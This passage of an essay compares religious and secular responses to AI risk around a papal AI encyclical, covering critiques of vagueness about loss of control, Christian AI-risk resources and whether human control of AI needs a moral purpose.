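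The strongest secular complaint is that religious writers rarely explain how people would lose control. An engineer who reads that humanity may become "enslaved to its own work" does not learn which system to stop, what to test or what would count as a warning. Some religious readers share the complaint. Su reports that the conservative writer Yuval Levin found Leo's definition of AI too narrow and dismissive to fully account for how AI could change the world. In *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, the researcher John Clark Levin concludes that the Church will soon need another encyclical to cover AGI and the other subjects Leo left out.

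Treviño thinks the encyclical reads like two documents mashed together, one about war and one about human nature. He recommends *Quo Vadis Humanitas*, which the Vatican's International Theological Commission issued on 4 March 2026, and credits it with acknowledging that developers increasingly foster AI instead of consciously designing it. He also warns that the Church's description of AI as unconscious statistics may become outdated. This matters for the argument about control because a believer who hears that AI only rearranges words will be unprepared when it does more.

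Some Christians have tried to supply the missing detail. Christians for Impact's *AI Risk* starts with Christian teaching and bad motives for building AI, then covers what current systems can do, how people might lose control of them, and which careers could help. It mainly claims that AI creates very significant risks, especially as it improves. *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, written for a Catholic publication and shared with effective altruists, looks to the Christian imagination for a sense of connection with future generations. That connection might persuade people to make sacrifices that a calculation about 100 million billion strangers would not.

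The more cautious *AI Toolkit* from CARE, a British Christian charity, advises Christians not to live in fear of doomsday predictions, because God holds history in his hands. Riedener draws an analogy with driving, where Christians who trust in providence still check their brakes as carefully as everyone else. CARE's advice is compatible with that, as long as nobody takes it as a reason to neglect precautions.

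The strongest religious complaint is that secular writers rarely say what control is for. If control means the ability to correct, stop and direct machines, a tyrant whose machines obey him has it. Bostrom writes of humanity's potential for "desirable" development, but people have to decide what is desirable. A perfectly aligned machine would also carry out an order like the one in Treviño's essay, though he does not use it to make this point. In 1 BC, a man named Hilarion wrote from Alexandria to his pregnant wife, Alis, telling her to keep the baby if it was a boy and cast it out if it was a girl.

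Some secular writers do ask about purposes. Häggström questions whether society should still organise itself around paid work when machines could free people from it, and finds Leo's defence of work superficial. Many others deliberately leave the question of purpose open so that people who disagree about the good life can still cooperate to avoid a takeover. They can argue that people who keep control can correct their moral mistakes later. The Roman state, for example, made killing infants a crime in 374, nearly four centuries after Hilarion's letter.

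But the Romans needed a reason as well as the power to change the law, and Christians had been condemning the practice for generations. Su's worry about disused virtues applies here. People who had let machines make their moral decisions for a century might still have the legal power to overrule them, but they would have had little practice in judging when to use it.
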